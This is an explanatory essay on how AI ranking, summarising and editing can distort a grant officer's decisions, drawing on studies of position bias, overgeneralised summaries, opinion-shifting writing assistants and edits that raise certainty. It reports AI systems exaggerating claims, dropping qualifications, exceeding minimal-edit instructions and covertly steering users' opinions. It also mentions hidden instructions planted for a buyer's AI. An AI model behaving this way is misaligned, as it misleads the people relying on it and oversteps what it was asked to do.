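Google does not show summaries at random, so the comparison does not prove that they caused the whole difference. They may appear more often for simple questions, which people would not have researched further anyway. Either way, very few people who saw a summary opened the sources it cited, so most would not have found out if it had misreported a source or left out a better one.

### How LLMs choose from a list

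An item's position in a list affects whether an LLM chooses it, even though the LLM takes in the whole list first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI shopping agents, which are LLMs that choose and buy products for people. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, varying the prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They also shuffled the products' positions at random, so an agent's preference for a position could not be due to better products tending to appear there.

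Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. Other things being equal, Claude was 3.4 times as likely to buy a product there as the same product directly below it, GPT-4.1 was 2.8 times as likely and Gemini 1.4 times. GPT-4.1 preferred the left column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. By these estimates, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would buy the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. A buyer with no position preference would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

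Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference, and the agents still favoured some positions when given a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page. Position preferences can also change without warning. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are weak evidence of which positions a current AI prefers.

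An AI that ranks 200 grant applications may not have the same biases as one that buys toothpaste. A grant officer can easily check whether the order of the files affects her shortlist by shuffling them, running the ranking again and comparing the two shortlists. If an application appears on only one of them, its place there depended partly on chance, and she should read it herself.

Allouah and colleagues also found that the agents bought only a few of the staplers on offer and never chose certain brands. When people shop for themselves, their tastes differ, so some will buy a stapler that most would rank third. If most of them used the same AI, that stapler might not sell at all. Grant applicants face a similar risk if every foundation in their field uses the same AI, because an application that it passes over at one foundation would probably fare no better at the others.

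Sellers can adapt to these preferences. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model used to shop. The method relies on wording that the buyer's AI tends to favour and doesn't require hidden instructions or false claims. Grant applicants could use it too.

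Simulated markets can show what might happen if many people delegated their shopping to AI, but some assume from the start that the AI favours products in certain positions. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), simulated shopping agents score each product, and the best position can add 1.30 to the score, while differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15. The position bonus is a modelling assumption, as the paper acknowledges, based partly on the results of Allouah and colleagues, so the simulation's results are not further evidence that LLMs favour certain positions. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation, is better suited to producing such evidence because LLMs act for the customers and businesses, searching, negotiating and trading with each other.

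### Ordering, filtering or flagging

The officer could have the AI order all 200 applications, filter out most of them, or only flag some for her attention. These arrangements differ in how likely she is to examine an application that the AI has underrated.

If the AI ranks all 200 applications, she can still open any of them, but the ones she doesn't reach have no effect on her decision. The advantage over filtering is that she chooses where to stop and can tell whether she has stopped too early. If the fortieth application is still good, she has a reason to read the forty-first.

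If the AI filters the applications, the officer doesn't see the ones it wrongly rejects. Suppose it shortlists 20 of 200 applications, and 18 of the 20 deserve to be there. The officer reads all 20, finds two weak ones and concludes that the AI is 90% accurate. But if 9 of the 180 rejected applications also deserved a place, the AI found only 18 of the 27 deserving applications, or 67%. She could work for years without learning that second figure.

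The officer never sees the good applications that the AI filter rejects, and the applicants are unlikely to know how their proposals compared with the others, so these mistakes are hard to notice. She will complain to the supplier about weak applications on the shortlist but never about good ones missing from it. The supplier may respond by making the filter stricter, which would please her but cause more good applications to be rejected.

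If the AI only flags applications, she still sees every file in its original order, with a mark on those that seem especially strong or have something missing. This protects underrated applications best, but it saves the least time. Skimming 200 files for ten minutes each would take 33 hours, more than a quarter of the 120 she has. She may also read unflagged files less carefully, so flags work best when they point to something she can quickly confirm, such as a missing budget. Flagging is feasible and probably worth the time for 200 applications, but for 2,000 she would need some sort of filter.

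### Checking the rejected applications

The officer can find out what a filter is hiding by reading some of the rejected applications, chosen at random. If 9 of the 180 deserved a place and she reads 30, the chance that she misses all nine is

(150/180) × (149/179) × … × (142/172) ≈ 0.19.

Each fraction is the chance that one more of the nine falls outside her sample, given that the earlier ones did. She therefore has about an 81% chance of finding at least one. Reading 50 would raise that chance to about 95%.

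This assumes that she recognises every deserving application she reads. If she recognises only half, her chance with 30 files falls to about 55%. Knowing that the AI has rejected a file could easily make her undervalue it, so a colleague should mix the 30 with the shortlisted applications and remove any sign of which ones the AI rejected.

If she finds even one application that deserved an award among the 30 she reads, she should change what she does. She originally guessed that 1% of the rejected applications deserved an award, which made reading each one worth £25, less than the £80 it cost. If the true figure is 5%, or 9 out of 180, reading each one is worth £125, and she should read the rest. She would break even at 3.2%. One find in 30 suggests a rate of about 3.3%, which is too close to that to settle the matter, but she could read another 20 or 30 before deciding.

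If she finds no deserving applications in a sample of 30, there could still be as many as 15 among the 180 (at 95% confidence), even if she never fails to recognise one. Finding none does make a widespread failure unlikely, such as a filter that rejects most applicants who write in plain prose.

The sample should be random, because an application that the AI has badly misjudged may be ranked 140th, and the officer would never find it by reading only those that just missed the shortlist. She might read a few of those near misses as well, since they are a sensible place to look for good projects. A random sample is not much use against someone who has arranged to bury a particular rival's application, because 30 files out of 180 would include that one only one time in six.

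The officer can at least sample the 180 rejected files, because she has them. Someone who asks a chatbot for the three best articles on a subject has no list of the ones it passed over. The nearest equivalent is to search another way, such as through a library catalogue or the references in a recent textbook, and see whether the chatbot left out anything important.

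## Having an AI summarise

The officer now has a shortlist of 20 applications and a half-page summary of each. Suppose one applicant wants money for an after-school reading programme. The applicant reports on page 3 that 14 of 20 pupils in two schools read faster after ten weeks, and on page 22 that the pilot had no comparison group and that a third school dropped out. The AI summarises this as "The programme improves children's reading, and the team is ready to expand."

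The AI made three judgements for her when it wrote that sentence. It left out the third school and the missing comparison group as unimportant. It turned a result about 20 pupils into a claim about children in general. It also used a confident tone. Tone can change even when the facts stay the same: "There was no comparison group, although most pupils improved" makes a project sound less worth funding than "Most pupils improved, although there was no comparison group".

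### What a summary leaves out

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is a fault only if the missing part mattered. Importance is hard to measure, so Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, used position in the source as a rough proxy. They had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews, then scored how closely each summary matched the first, middle and last third of its source. In 10.12% of cases, the summary matched the first third better than the middle third by more than a set margin.

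That figure depends on the margin, which the researchers chose as a rule of thumb. They also assumed that all parts of an interview matter equally. The academic who oversaw the paper's peer review objected that if this were true, there would be no point in summarising. An AI that concentrates on the opening of a news interview may be summarising it well. The same focus is more worrying with grant applications, because applicants tend to describe their aims first and their difficulties later.

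### How strongly it states what it keeps

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether LLMs make scientific findings sound broader than they are. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten LLMs and looked for three changes, all of which could happen to the reading programme:

- A result about a particular group becomes a claim about a whole category ("14 of 20 pupils read faster" becomes "children read faster").
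- The past tense becomes the present ("the programme improved reading" becomes "the programme improves reading").
- A finding becomes a recommendation ("pupils improved" becomes "schools should adopt the programme").

Twenty of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of these broad claims, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. Telling it to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Across the models, that instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, so an officer who adds "be accurate" to her request may make the problem worse.

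The models differed widely. LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in about 70% of cases, while summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so later releases have not necessarily fixed the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, so their figures do not measure how current models behave.

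They also compared AI summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. They report that the odds of containing broad claims were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries. That sounds larger than the difference in percentages. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a broad claim, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would. The comparison included only GPT models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

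A broad claim can be correct, and Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence justified it. Using the present tense is also a mild form of exaggeration. The difference still matters to the officer, because when she reads "improves children's reading" she has no reason to ask how many children took part. An AI that edits her own letters can strengthen a claim in the same way, but she at least knows what she meant to say in them.

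### The tone of the whole

Alessa and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label the tone of every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases. For product reviews alone, the average was about 22%. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small or already old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B.

Some of these changes are probably labelling mistakes. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on reviews and summaries were independent, its labels would differ in about 15% of pairs (1 − 0.92²) even if the tone never changed. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a review and its summary have much in common, but the true rate of tone changes could be well below 26%.

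Even a real change of tone isn't always a distortion. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a tablet review that praises the apps and the price, complains about storage and ends with the customer returning the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative. The summary dropped the line "I still really enjoy it most of the time", but someone deciding whether to buy the tablet might well find the negative summary more useful.

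In the study's shopping experiment, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original and 84% after reading the summary. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%.

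Accounts differ on how the researchers chose the reviews. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that they picked reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions. In their reply to the peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues say they used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. This matters because such summaries are rare. They made up only about 4% of review summaries in the earlier version of the paper, which covered four models. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points and the rest had no effect, AI summaries would lead to about one extra purchase per 100 summaries read. Even that may be an overestimate, because the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably put some buyers off.

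The sample is small, but the effect is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which is higher than 70 people could produce with one answer each, so each person must have judged several products. Treating those answers as independent overstates how certain the result is, because some people say yes to most things. Even with only one answer per person and 35 people in each group, the difference of 32 percentage points would have a 95% range of about 11 to 53.

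The experiment gives good evidence that people follow a summary that has reversed a review's tone. It can't show whether AI reverses tone more often than human summarisers do, because the study had no human summaries. No one read a faithful AI summary either, so part of the effect could come from reading something short instead of a long, rambling review.

People's stated intentions may also overstate what they would do with their own money. The price participants were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Lee analysed 427,368 observations of customer behaviour and found that review summaries with only positive points led to slightly more appointments with dealers but had no clear effect on purchases.

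### The 60% figure

The 60% "hallucination" rate that press reports often cite from the same study comes from a separate test unrelated to shopping. Alessa and colleagues gave models short descriptions of political news from after the models' training had ended, along with false versions, and asked whether each was true. Live Science wrongly says the hallucinations happened when people asked about the reviews.

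The figure of 60.33% matches the average share of true news items that three small models failed to confirm, but results varied widely between models. Llama 3 8B failed to confirm 25% of the true items but also accepted 58% of the false ones. Phi-3-mini labelled almost everything false, so it failed to confirm 91% of the true items. The three models still failed to confirm 55% of true items from 2016 to 2020, before their training ended, so the recency of the news doesn't explain most of the failures.

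None of this measures how often an AI makes things up when summarising a document it has been given, which is what the officer needs to know.

### Answers about the news

When someone asks a chatbot about the news, it chooses the sources as well as summarising them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

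The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. The EBU adds that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average.

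The headline figure of 45% therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the answers were false, because an accurate answer can still credit the wrong broadcaster or cite nothing that supports it. But bad sourcing makes the other errors harder for readers to find. A BBC/EBU guide to the assistants' failures also lists an over-confident tone, which discourages people from checking.

The BBC/EBU report found improvements since an earlier BBC study but says the results are not directly comparable, because the first study involved only one broadcaster. The German broadcaster DW says in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members are looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Regular repeats are necessary because companies update these assistants far more often than once a year.

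### Steering with true sentences

A reader can catch an invented detail or an exaggeration by checking the source. But a summary can steer her even when every sentence in it is true, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows. In its example, a prosecutor must report results honestly to a judge but can sway the judge by choosing what to investigate. The same reasoning applies to a seller whose AI summarises product information for a buyer.

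Suppose 30 of every 100 products are good and 70 are bad. The buyer knows this but can't tell which are which, and she buys a product only if the chance that it is good is at least 50%. With no further information she buys nothing, but if she could tell them apart, she would buy the 30 good ones.

The seller can do better by choosing what the summary reports. Suppose each product has taken an easy test and a strict one. The good products passed both. The bad products all failed the strict test, but 30 of the 70 passed the easy one. The seller has the AI report the easy test's result and omit the strict test's.

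The summaries now report, truthfully, that 60 products passed. Half of these are good, so the buyer gives each a 50% chance of being good and buys all 60. She would buy half as many if she knew which ones were good.

The seller can't push this any further. If a share *q* of the bad products pass the test, the chance that a product is good, given that it passed, is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 · *q*).

This equals 50% when *q* is 3/7, meaning 30 of the 70 bad products pass. If one more bad product passed, the chance would fall below 50% and she would stop buying. He can therefore sell at most 60% of the products, which is the starting chance divided by the chance she requires (0.3/0.5).

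These summaries leave the buyer no better off than if she had bought nothing. Suppose a good product leaves her £10 better off and a bad one £10 worse off, which is why she requires a 50% chance that a product is good. With full information, she would gain £300 on every 100 products. With the seller's summaries, she gains £300 on the good ones and loses £300 on the bad ones.

The model assumes that the seller settles on the test in advance, reports its result honestly and can find a test that the right share of bad products will pass. It also assumes that the buyer knows how the seller chose the test. Kamenica (2019), reviewing later work, explains that the theory concerns people who understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally.

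Real sellers may not have such a convenient test, but real buyers are usually easier to steer. If the buyer took "passed" to mean "good", the seller could sell all 100 by reporting a test that every product passes. The seller doesn't have to run the AI himself either, since a website can hide instructions to the buyer's AI in a "Summarize with AI" button.

Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. In the model, nothing is hidden from the buyer, so on Susser and colleagues' account the seller does not manipulate her. On Klenk's account, he does manipulate her if he picked the easy test because it sells products and didn't care whether she learned anything useful from it.

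### What a second source changes

The most important assumption is that the buyer has no other source of information about each product. Suppose she also consults an independent reviewer who is right 80% of the time about good and bad products alike. Of the 60 products that passed the easy test, the reviewer recommends 24 of the 30 good ones and 6 of the 30 bad ones. Of these 60, a product he recommends has an 80% chance of being good, and one he rejects has a 20% chance. She buys only the 30 he recommends, and gains £180 instead of nothing.

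If the seller knows about the reviewer, he could praise fewer products and choose them strictly enough that she would buy them even after a bad review. Calculated as before, the most he could then sell is about 43 out of 100. She would gain £100, the same as if she ignored him and followed only the reviewer. A second source therefore protects her even from a seller who plans around it, though it can't make his summaries useful to her.

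Unlike the reviewer, a second AI that summarises the same product page would not be an independent check. It would have information only about the easy test, so the buyer would stay at 50% and the seller would keep his 60 sales. If the officer wants another chatbot to confirm a summary, she needs to give it the application. For claims about the pilot, she might do better to phone one of the schools.

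### Comparing a summary with its source

The officer can test the AI's summaries by reading some of the applications first. For each one, she should list the main claims and their qualifications, such as how many people took part, what the team compared them with and what went wrong. She should also note whether she is inclined to fund it. She should read the summary only after that, and compare it with her notes. If she read the summary first, she would tend to look for the points it mentions and might miss something important on page 22.

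For the reading programme, the comparison might look like this:

| Officer's notes on the application | AI summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 pupils in two schools read faster | "The programme improves children's reading" | Stronger claim |
| No comparison group | No mention | Omission |
| A third school dropped out | No mention | Omission |
| Promising, but too early to expand | "The team is ready to expand" | More favourable tone |

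Doing this for all 20 applications would take as long as working without summaries, so she could do it for four chosen at random. If those four contain 20 important qualifications and the AI dropped six, she should expect similar losses in the other 16 summaries. If it dropped none, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), or higher if omissions tend to cluster in particular applications.

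She should adjust her requests based on what she finds. If the AI keeps leaving out sample sizes and failed pilots, she can have it list those for every application, with page numbers, and look up each one in a minute or so. She should check "None reported" entries most carefully, because they have no page number to look up.

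## Having an AI draft and edit

The officer has decided to refuse the reading programme this year. She noted only that it was "promising, but too early to expand", so she has to work out her reasons as she writes to the applicant. She thinks first of the small number of pupils, then realises that a bigger pilot would have left her just as doubtful, because her real concern is the lack of a comparison group.

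Linda Flower, a scholar of rhetoric, and John Hayes, a psychologist, developed a model of writing in which people propose ideas, put them into language, write them down and evaluate the result. The ideas come from memory, prompted by the topic and the intended reader. An officer who lets an AI write the refusal letter starts by evaluating its draft. If the AI writes "The pilot involved too few pupils", she can see that this is true and justifies a refusal, so she will probably keep it. She may never find out that her main objection was something else.

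### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI's suggestions change what people think as well as what they write. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation when they paused for about a second and a half. The researchers had secretly prompted the assistant to argue in favour of social media with one group and against it with the other. Writers could accept a suggestion, ask for another or keep typing.

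Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

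The effect on participants' writing was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, perhaps because they were paid and accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. It was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the AI's words.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but couldn't measure how each person's opinion changed. Four of the five researchers later worked on a larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Its two experiments included 2,582 people in total, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

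In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

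About 30% of the people who were offered suggestions accepted none of them, yet their attitudes also shifted. They were probably not typical, since people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the 30% began further from the AI's position than the control group, and comparing the two groups would understate how much the 30% shifted.

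The second experiment measured how individuals' opinions changed. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then asked each to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People's opinions moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not.

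### Why warnings failed

Some people in the second experiment received a warning before they wrote, and others learned about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes.

Accounts of the warning differ. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people the AI was going to be biased, or had been. If Naaman is right, the warning's failure is more worrying, because a notice about mistakes would not lead people to expect suggestions that all favour one side.

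A warning may fail because a writer doesn't know what she would have written without the AI, so she can't tell how far to correct her opinion on a topic such as the death penalty. Most participants also didn't think there was anything to correct. About three quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Warnings may work better when the AI is openly arguing with someone. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of a view that academic economists share, in conversations of three rounds. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Someone in a conversation knows which arguments are the AI's and can discount them. That may be harder for someone who has finished an essay with an AI's help, because the arguments in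 it are partly her own.

The failed warnings also bear on whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser and colleagues hold that someone who knows about an influence can take it into account when deciding. The participants who received the warning knew about the bias in some sense, yet their views still shifted. Susser and colleagues could answer that hearing a general warning is different from noticing an influence while it operates. That is a fair reply, but it means disclosing the influence isn't enough to make it open.

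Researchers deliberately made the assistants in both studies one-sided. In 2023, judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the AI suggested took the intended side. The results therefore show what an operator could do with a writing assistant, but not how far an ordinary one shifts opinions. The models are also several years old, though there is no obvious reason more fluent suggestions from newer models would have less effect.

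### Judging suggestions instead of having ideas

To find out what happens while people write, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased AI assistant. Right after each session, they played it back and asked each person to recall their thoughts at each point. They also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. These records come from the 2023 experiment, so they help explain its results but don't independently confirm them.

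The interviews suggested a process with three steps:

- A suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and she stops thinking and reads it.
- She asks herself whether she agrees with it. If she does, or at least doesn't object, she often keeps it.
- She adapts it by changing the wording or adding an example from her own life, but usually keeps the underlying idea.

Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*. One participant had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". That is a low standard, since many true things can be said about social media and a writer has room for only a few. Another participant disliked the assistant's cheerful view and argued against it, so even the objections were about topics the AI had chosen.

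Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything. But they could not choose which ideas the AI showed them, just as the officer does not choose which applications reach her shortlist.

The 2023 records support parts of this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They had suggestions on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimated that the control group's pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions, so people with an assistant probably spent much of the extra time reading and judging the suggestions.

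The assistants also influenced what people wrote about. People with the critical assistant wrote more than the control group about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so this is good evidence that the suggestions caused the difference.

The researchers also found that people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times the odds counting only words they had typed themselves. This result is harder to interpret because the assistant continued whatever people had already written. Someone who began a sentence about addiction was likely to get a suggestion about addiction, so some of the link came from writers influencing the suggestions.

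### Why opinions shift, and for how long

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contained arguments people hadn't thought of, but the evidence for it is mixed. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the AI. But a fixed list of the same kind of arguments had less effect in Williams-Ceci's first experiment. In the 2023 experiment, people's writing leaned towards the AI's side from the first sentence, whereas new arguments might be expected to persuade them gradually.

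Neither finding rules this explanation out. People may skim a list they're given before they start writing, but a suggestion appears at the cursor just when they need something to say. The comparison shows that how an AI presents its arguments matters, but the arguments themselves could still account for much of the effect.

People might also have deferred to the assistant as an expert. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of those who agreed with it thought it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed thought it was not knowledgeable. But Jakesch and colleagues found no sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with it.

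Williams-Ceci suspects that what people write changes what they think, and she mentions three ways this could happen. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from what they wrote. Or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The third explanation best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, because it doesn't require them to have written anything the AI proposed. The experiments weren't designed to test which explanation is right.

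Nobody knows how long the shifts last, because the researchers measured only short-term effects. If opinions shift just because the AI's arguments are easier to recall, the effect should fade as people forget them, but if people infer their opinions from what they wrote, the effect could return whenever they reread their text. The officer might again take the AI's reason for a refusal as her own if she rereads the letter when the applicant reapplies.

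### What changes when an AI edits

An officer who writes the letter herself and asks an AI only to correct it avoids much of this problem, since she has already worked out her reasons. But the AI can still change what she wrote.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and LLMs revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars, collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to three LLMs with various instructions, including to correct only the grammar or to make only necessary edits. They represented every version as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the LLMs' revisions moved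 them much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the LLMs were asked for minimal edits.

One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". An LLM that was supposed to correct the grammar deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently". It also wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's claim and doesn't support the conclusion.

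There are two reasons for caution about the wider result. The experts' comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so an LLM that was given them and told to fix only grammar had conflicting instructions. The distance between two versions reflects changes in vocabulary and tone as well as argument, so it doesn't show how often an edit changed a conclusion. But the LLMs clearly did more than they were told to. Under instructions to make minimal edits, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%.

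In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They used another LLM to judge whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one example, a report listed lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

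These judgements are somewhat subjective. The 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly, although the LLM's ratings matched their average opinion better than a typical individual's did. Paraphrasing also changes more words than correcting grammar, so a light edit should alter certainty less often. Asking the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

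Changes in meaning can accumulate over repeated edits. A Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An officer who asks for a shorter letter, then a warmer one, then a final polish should compare the last version with her original, because each change may look harmless on its own.

### Counting the claims in a letter

Suppose the officer writes this to the reading programme, with each claim numbered:

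> (1) We could not fund your project in this round. (2) The pilot results look promising, (3) but only 20 pupils took part (4) and there was no comparison group. (5) We were not sure that the programme would work in larger schools. (6) It may be worth applying again next year.

She asks an AI to correct the grammar and make the letter crisper, and gets this:

> (1) We are unable to fund your project. (2) The pilot results are promising, (3) but only 20 pupils took part, (7) which is too few to demonstrate impact. (5) The programme is not suited to larger schools. (6) We encourage you to apply again next year.

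Her draft has six claims and four hedges, counting as a hedge any wording that limits a claim or expresses doubt about it: "in this round", "look", "not sure" and "may". The edited letter has no hedges. Its claims compare with hers as follows:

| Claim | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No grant in this round | Strengthened | The refusal no longer has a time limit |
| 2. Results look promising | Strengthened | An impression becomes a fact |
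| 3. Only 20 pupils took part | None | None |
| 4. No comparison group | Lost | Her main reason is missing |
| 5. Not sure about larger schools | Strengthened | A doubt becomes a finding |
| 6. May be worth reapplying | Strengthened | A possibility becomes encouragement |
| 7. Too few pupils to demonstrate impact | Added | The applicant gets a reason she did not give |

The AI left only one of the six claims unchanged. It omitted one, strengthened four and added a new one. The letter still reads well and refuses the grant, so she could easily sign it.

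The lost claim and the added one do the most harm together. The applicant will conclude that the pilot was too small, spend a year rerunning it with 200 pupils and still have no comparison group. The officer will then have to refuse the application again, for the reason she meant to give the first time.

The edit made claims 2 and 6 kinder and claim 5 harsher. The letter as a whole seems about as friendly as before, so checking its overall tone would not catch these changes.

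Software can count hedges. *Style over Substance* (2026), a study of how LLMs review scientific papers, measures hedges and "boosters" (words that make a claim sound more confident) per 1,000 words. Counting is useful for long documents, but it would miss the comparison group. For a short letter, it is better to number the claims by hand, which takes a few minutes. A word processor's document comparison can then show her every changed word, and because it doesn't interpret the text, it won't make the same mistakes as the AI.

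### When many people use the same AI

If an AI edits everyone's writing in the same direction, people who use it will sound more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 with access to an LLM, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays were about as varied as those of the 45 without access. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and their essays were much more alike.

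The researchers report that those heavy users were also 68.9% more likely than the control group to remain neutral on the question. If 20% of the control group's essays had been neutral, for example, about 34% of the heavy users' would have been. The LLM may not have caused the whole difference, because people chose how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion may have been happier to let it write the essay. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was.

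Similar style and similar content have different consequences. If 50 applicants use the same AI to edit their applications, the officer can no longer tell much about them from their prose. This may be an improvement, because good prose is weak evidence that someone can run a reading programme. It is worse if the AI also steers them towards the same aims, methods and justifications, because the foundation would then see fewer distinct ideas among 200 applications. The officer could not recover the ideas that applicants dropped, however carefully she or he read.

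Bhat and colleagues found that people who wrote with an AI assistant covered a smaller range of topics than those who wrote alone. This was partly a result of the experiment's design, because each assistant argued for only one side.

### The case for AI editing

People writing in a second language have the most to gain from AI editing. A scientist with an excellent project and shaky English competes with applicants who have written English all their lives, and whoever ranks the applications, human or AI, may mistake fluency for quality. Colleagues or professional editors can help, but not everyone has access to them. An AI can correct the articles and prepositions in a 30-page application in minutes.

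Human writers distort certainty too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the media exaggerate about 30% of the scientific findings they report. A hurried colleague might also have cut the comparison group from the officer's letter. The alternative to an AI edit is often an imperfect human edit or no edit, and an unedited letter full of errors can also mislead an applicant.

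A second-language writer can get these benefits without having the AI rewrite anything, by asking for a list of errors with a correction for each and making the changes himself. This is slower, but it prevents most unwanted changes to his argument. Preventing them matters more for him than for a native speaker, because he is probably less likely to notice that "may improve" has become "improves", or that a new phrase is stronger than he intended.

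There is little evidence here on how often that happens. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers for their writing experiment, and they caution that results may differ for others. They also cite research in which AI assistance made non-Western people's writing more Western in style. Some applicants to a Western foundation may want that change, but they should be able to choose whether to make it.

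### Writing first or starting from an AI draft

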